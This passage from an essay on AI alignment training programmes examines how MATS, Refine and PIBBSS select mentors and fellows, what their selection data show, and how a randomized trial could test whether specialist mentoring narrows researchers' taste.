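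It may also have been too early to judge Refine after a few weeks. In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a small organization with an unusual plan for giving an AI system a mathematically defined goal. But four of the five participants had been thinking about alignment before Refine, so it is hard to know how much the programme contributed to their later work.

Conjecture ran no second cohort, partly because Shimi had come to doubt the goal of producing researchers with new agendas, which leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. Shimi thought this could make sense if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but preferred to work on the question directly. That is a good reason for Shimi to stop, but it gives little evidence about whether a better-run Refine would succeed.

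### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) calls its scholars fellows. It describes its selection as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects.

For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. They asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants from 1 to 10, with each adviser mostly rating people in their own area, and a typical applicant got four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 or more. To make the research more varied, it also accepted some people who averaged between 5 and 7, partly because it suspected its advisers were biased.

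That exception lets MATS admit someone rated 10, 9, 4 and 4, whose average of 6.75 is just below the cut-off. This applicant may well have more unusual taste than someone rated 7 by everybody, who gets in without the exception. But MATS would normally reject an applicant rated 10, 3, 3 and 3, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule might have supported.

Most of the twelve advisers listed several fields. Six worked on interpretability, six on AI control or on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and only one on agent foundations. The results don't show an obvious bias towards the advisers' own subjects.

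| Research area | Share of mentor applicants | Share of accepted mentors | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21% | 29% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Interpretability | 28% | 18% | 23% |
| Governance and strategy | 17% | 16% | 10% |
| Agency, including agent foundations | 17% | 16% | 13% |

Interpretability's share of the mentors fell the most even though the field had six advisers, perhaps because specialists judge their own field more harshly, as Boudreau and colleagues found, or because MATS wanted fewer mentors in a crowded area. Agency kept almost all of its share. But these figures only cover people who applied to mentor for MATS, so we can't tell from them which kinds of researcher never applied.

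MATS at first kept the advisers anonymous so that they could be frank. One commenter objected that summary statistics gave outsiders no way to check the chain, and MATS then named ten of the twelve, including Shlegeris and Nanda. It added several more for the summer of 2025. One of them, Gietelink Oldenziel, had taken part in the programme for unusual thinkers, which was meant to complement MATS, and now helps to choose MATS mentors.

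### How mentors choose fellows

MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, up from 98 and 57 a year earlier. About 2,200 people applied. Each mentor or team had previously reviewed its own applicants, but in 2026 MATS first reviewed all applications centrally. A language model screened the applications and scored them against a common guide, and mentors then ranked the applicants who passed.

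Many teams hiring for experimental projects also tested research taste by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of an unsigned and apparently internal analysis from May 2026, compares the test results with the mentors' choices.

| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Share that at least one team ranked |
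|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for cheating with AI | 24 | 12% |

In a random pair of applicants, one ranked by a team and one ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher taste test score about 63% of the time. The main application score predicted ranking equally well among the same people, yet the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the taste test seems to measure something that the rest of the application misses. But the teams evidently knew about the test results, since they mostly passed over applicants flagged for cheating, who had scored very well. Some of the test's apparent success may therefore come from mentors using the results to rank applicants.

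For its January 2027 cohort, MATS gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standard tests of taste and technical skill before they apply to particular mentors. This could make taste within the programme more uniform, because any mistake in a shared test affects every applicant to the track. Applicants to the other six tracks, which include theory, don't take these tests.

Mentors differ in what they look for. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that interpretability teams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight teams cared more about software engineering and soft skills. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda lists "good taste" among the things he values, along with clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. His ideal application teaches him something new by proposing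 a hypothesis about a model and weighing the evidence for and against it. An applicant could do that by proving Nanda wrong, so the test is fairly open to people whose taste differs from his.

*Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* reports that mentors rarely mentioned better judgement or research taste, although the interviewer was listening for such remarks. The closest common answer was that junior researchers should have "strong and concrete models of AI safety". One commenter suspected that the mentors were being polite, because the skills they named tend to go with being smarter. The mentors may also have been describing taste without using the word, since a mentor who finds an applicant's models of AI safety strong and concrete probably agrees with a fair amount of them.

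### Does the filter find good researchers?

MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows during the programme on subject skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the application information together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in these ratings in three cohorts. Each analysis included only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the explained variation is due to chance.

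A standard coding test did especially badly. MATS (2026) found in three cohorts that scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Selection can produce this result even if coding skill matters. If MATS admits mainly people with high coding scores, the fellows' scores will all be similar, and small differences among them may not matter much. An applicant with a very low score might still have struggled if admitted.

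The ratings are an even bigger problem for studying taste. A single impression of overall quality accounts for 60–70% of the variation in them, so a mentor who likes a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. None of the four ratings measures whether the fellow had ideas that the mentor wouldn't have had. A fellow who thinks the mentor's whole agenda is mistaken could be right and still get a low score.

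References from AI safety organizations helped applicants more than any other kind. They may well be the most informative, but a linguist who knows nobody in the field won't have one. MATS has also described advertising mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on job boards, and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Shimi blamed much the same places for Refine's uniform pool. More recently, MATS has invited people whom the usual routes might overlook, including technical researchers with no background in machine learning.

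### What fellows learn and where they go

Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. *Applying to MATS* says that fellows usually settle the project with the mentor in the first weeks, while they learn how the mentor likes to work and what "good progress" looks like. This is how taste normally passes from one person to another, though mentors differ a lot. *Picking mentors for research programmes*, written by a participant, reports that some mentors mostly wanted engineers to carry out their experiments.

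In 2023, *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (MATS was then called SERI MATS) criticized this way of learning. The letter argued that university students pick up their ideas of good science from advisers by "osmosis", which takes years and depends on how well the adviser understands the subject. MATS fellows had a few months. The letter therefore asked for seminars on the philosophy of science, research methods and strategy, having found hardly any in the programme.

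MATS replied that it already ran workshops on research strategy and had staff who advised fellows separately from their mentors. It wanted fellows to develop breadth, depth and originality, but did not endorse "maximizing originality". The letter's author wanted even less variety than Shimi did, and guessed that the field had enough people and time for only five to seven conceptual approaches, or fewer. The MATS organizer thought there was some chance that alignment needed a radically new approach. So the two sides argued mostly about how to teach judgement, and neither asked for a second Refine.

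MATS may once have been closer to Refine. A participant in its winter 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than the apprenticeships that followed. But according to MATS's announcement from the time, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, Hubinger picked the posts that participants could work on and judged the results to decide who would go on to do original research with a mentor, though that later research may have been open-ended.

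MATS reports that it has trained more than 630 researchers, who have written over 215 publications, and that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It also reports that about 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded a company or nonprofit in the field, so an apprenticeship evidently doesn't stop everyone from starting something new. One of these organisations is Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, an unusual branch of mathematics, to study how networks change during training.

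MATS also surveyed its alumni in late 2025. Among 123 respondents who credited the programme with a benefit, 32 named greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. People who had done well were probably more likely to answer. If these answers are typical, though, much of the benefit comes from being accepted by the field, which gives fellows a reason to do work that the field already likes.

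In August 2026 MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months, with the first residents starting in early 2027. One of its three tracks is only for people founding new research agendas or organizations, and excludes anyone who wants to join or extend an existing agenda. Applicants need research experience or other evidence of ability, and residents get up to eight times as long as Refine's participants had. This addresses two of Shimi's criticisms, weak selection and too little preparation, but perhaps not the one about the pool.

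### Recruiting from other disciplines

Another way to get people with different taste is to find researchers who developed theirs elsewhere. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has done this since 2022. The organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship is still called PIBBSS.

PIBBSS recruits from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems and philosophy for about three months of funded research. Its first winter fellowship began in Cape Town in November 2026. In the announcement, PIBBSS also invited people from linguistics, media studies and the humanities, and offered to match them with mentors and help them develop projects. Shimi had called PIBBSS the most successful at assembling a varied cohort, but thought even it had trouble reaching the fields furthest from alignment.

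A neuroscientist who joins PIBBSS after ten years in a laboratory has firm views about what counts as a good experiment, and three months with a mentor probably won't erase them. Recruiting such people seems a more reliable source of variety than asking people who have read the same websites to think differently. But the neuroscientist may bring a standard answer from neuroscience to a question that alignment researchers aren't asking.

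Past PIBBSS fellows have gone to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford and Harvard, or have started their own safety organizations. PIBBSS doesn't give numbers in the announcement. We also can't tell from a list of employers whether a biologist who went to Anthropic changed how anyone there thinks or just learned to work as the others did.

### Why the scores can't settle it

None of Refine's five participants produced a radically different agenda, but this result is compatible with almost any view of the idea behind the programme. If each participant had a 45% chance of producing one, a group of five would still produce none about 5% of the time. Counting every organization founded by MATS alumni as a new agenda, which is generous, gives MATS a rate of 10%. At that rate, five people would produce none 59% of the time, so Refine could have been as good as MATS at producing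 new agendas and still have produced none.

The programmes also had different goals. MATS was partly meant to prepare people for existing organizations, so a fellow who joins Redwood Research to work on control is a success for MATS but would have been a failure for Refine. The Refine participant who went into field-building would also have been a success by MATS's standards.

Neither has a control group. MATS asked one summer cohort what they might have done without the programme, and 50% said independent research, 46% independent study and 41% a job at a technology company (they could choose several). Many of them might have ended up in alignment anyway. MATS could learn more by comparing the about 63 applicants on its summer 2026 waiting list with those who only just got in, which would give a rough idea of what the programme adds.

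### What a better trial would measure

The main question is whether specialist mentors make newcomers think more alike than generalist mentors do. MATS or a similar programme could test this by randomly assigning applicants who would accept either kind of mentor. It would need several generalists, because with only one, such as Shimi, nobody could separate the effect of generalist mentoring from the effect of that mentor's own taste.

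After two years, the organizers would measure how far each participant's research topics had diverged from the mentor's. They would have to compare the wording of papers and posts, because two years is too short for citation links to be reliable. They would also need to measure the distance to the nearest established agenda, because someone who trains under an interpretability researcher and then joins a control team has moved far from the mentor's topics without adding variety to the field.

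People can change topics without changing their taste, so participants should also rank unfamiliar proposals before and after the programme, as in the test of mentors and students proposed earlier. The organizers would also count everyone who left the field, so that a few bold researchers who stayed don't make the programme look better than it was.

Quality is the hardest thing to measure. Topic divergence doesn't capture it, since random text would score very well. Judges from several schools could rate the work without knowing which kind of mentor each person had. The organizers should keep the ratings separate, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, because an average could hide that one judge saw promise in an unusual agenda.

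A trial that counted only new agendas would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one. Topic divergence gives a measurement for every participant, so about 63 in each group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, for a total of 126, only slightly more than MATS took in the summer of 2026. Two years may be too soon to judge the quality of the work, since the students of future prizewinners lagged behind for about ten years, but it should be long enough to find out whether people who trained with generalists are working on anything different.
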